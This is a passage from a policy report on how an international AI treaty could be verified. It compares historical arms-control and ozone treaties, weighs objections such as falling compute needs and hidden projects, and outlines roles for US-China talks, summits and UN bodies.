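| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | An 18-nation committee in Geneva that reported to the UN | United States and Soviet Union | About three years, after a decade of debate at the UN | International inspectors in states without nuclear weapons |
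| First strategic arms agreements (SALT I), 1972 | The two governments, in Helsinki and Vienna | United States and Soviet Union | Two and a half years | Satellites and other national means |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | The two governments, in Geneva | United States and Soviet Union | Six years, with a break of more than a year | Inspectors at missile sites and factories |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | UN Environment Programme | United States and European Community, the main producers | Nine months, after a framework convention in 1985 | National reports and measurements of the air |

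UN bodies hosted two of these negotiations, but the states with the most to give up settled the central terms. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the non-proliferation treaty, which the other members then amended. These precedents favour an early deal between the United States and China on AI, followed by a wider negotiation.

Governments also wrote treaties that limited only what they could already check. The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspections for decades, so the test ban of 1963 left out underground explosions, which were hard to detect from abroad. Inspectors gained regular access to Soviet missile sites only after Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. An early AI treaty might likewise cover only the largest data centres.

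AI most resembles nuclear weapons in its need for computing hardware, because both depend on a scarce input that few facilities can produce. But the chips that train a forbidden model also run hospital and accounting software, whereas missiles had no civilian use. Inspectors could watch the Soviet Union destroy a missile, but a trained model fits on a few disks, so they could never be sure that a developer had deleted every copy.

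The ozone treaty resembles an AI agreement in that a few producers made most of the dangerous product. It also offers a model for enforcement without force. Its members banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, and members of an AI treaty could likewise refuse to sell chips to outsiders. The two cases differ in that manufacturers could replace the chemicals at a bearable cost, and no army needed them to stay ahead of a rival. Cheating on the ozone treaty could also be detected in the atmosphere, while a secret AI training run could not. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of a banned gas, others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

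### Objections and replies

Critics point out that better methods keep reducing the computing power a developer needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations required for a given capability fall to a third each year. At that rate, work that takes 100,000 chips today would take fewer than 10,000 in just over two years, and the site could become too small for satellites to find reliably. Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research that produces these gains, though they admit that this is normally a bad idea. Inspectors would also find this part of the plan the hardest to check, because such research doesn't need a large, visible facility. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that studies of such checks could help people evade them. If research restrictions fail, a treaty can still provide extra time, but probably years rather than decades.

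Hidden projects are a more familiar worry, and a reasonable one given the roughly one million untraced chips. Supporters reply that detection needs to be likely, not certain. In the low-risk example, an agreement could hold if the chance of catching a cheat in time exceeded about 69%. Three independent methods, each with a 40% chance of success, would together have a 78% chance. But a government trying to cheat would try to defeat all three at once, so their failures would not be fully independent.

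Even proof of cheating might change little if the cheater is a great power with a veto in the Security Council. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions first and, if those fail, measures to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a dangerous project. This might work against a small state, but it carries the same risk of war as deterrence by sabotage if used against either superpower. The realistic penalty is that the injured side resumes its own development, which deters cheating only if that side can still catch up. A party may also leave the treaty, as the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of a violation. Most such treaties require months of notice, which at least gives the other side a warning.

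The system could also concentrate too much power. A government that tracks chips and interviews researchers could use the same powers against its critics. Ansari thinks many states would reject any arrangement that let others switch off their chips remotely. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, control of superintelligence might rest with one to ten people. Their reply is strong if superintelligence is close but weak if it is decades away, because the surveillance would begin immediately. Requiring several governments to approve any shutdown would reduce the danger, as would a narrow scope. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas the MIRI limit of 16 chips would cover university laboratories.

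Finally, a halt would delay benefits such as new medicines. Scher and colleagues would allow existing models and specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but concede that their plan would sacrifice useful AI, the American lead and some of the money investors have put into the industry. IFP's conditional slowdown would sacrifice much less but be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to distinguish dangerous research from permitted work on the same chips. In general, treaties that sacrifice less are harder to verify.

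Neither government is close to accepting any version of a binding treaty. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Scher and colleagues also say the political will does not exist, and propose starting with transparency measures. Baker and colleagues note that shocks can change what governments will accept, as the Cuban missile crisis did. Verification tools take years to build and a crisis may leave only weeks to act, so there is good reason to start building them before governments agree to a treaty.

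### Which steps each forum could host

The US-China AI Dialogue is the natural place for the first technical work. IFP recommends that Washington use it to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. The two sides could start by defining a large training run, then test monitoring equipment in a data centre that holds no secrets, with engineers from each country trying to fool it. Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool resources can already be verified, so the two governments could pay for such a site together before they agreed on any limit. They could later use the incident channel to ask about suspicious sites. Talks on limiting military AI would also have to begin in the Dialogue, because the summits and the UN's civilian bodies exclude the subject.

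A summit could bring in other countries and the companies. Switzerland, which will host the 2027 summit, could offer a neutral location for the shared computers that inspectors need to repeat parts of a training run. Companies could volunteer a data centre for a trial inspection, and the safety institutes could publish common methods for evaluating models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that the summits and the network of institutes lead to an international AI agency, which would set standards and conduct inspections. Its inspectors could not check both the United States and China unless China joined this work.

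UN bodies would be most useful at the beginning and end of negotiations. The Scientific Panel could assess which verification methods work, giving both powers evidence that neither had produced alone. Once the United States and China had settled the main terms, the General Assembly could debate the text and recommend it to all members, as it did with the non-proliferation treaty in 1968. Countries that make chips or host large data centres would matter most at that stage, especially the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and the Gulf states. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, is not a UN member, and Beijing would object to its signing as a state. The negotiators would therefore need a separate arrangement to put inspectors in Taiwanese factories.
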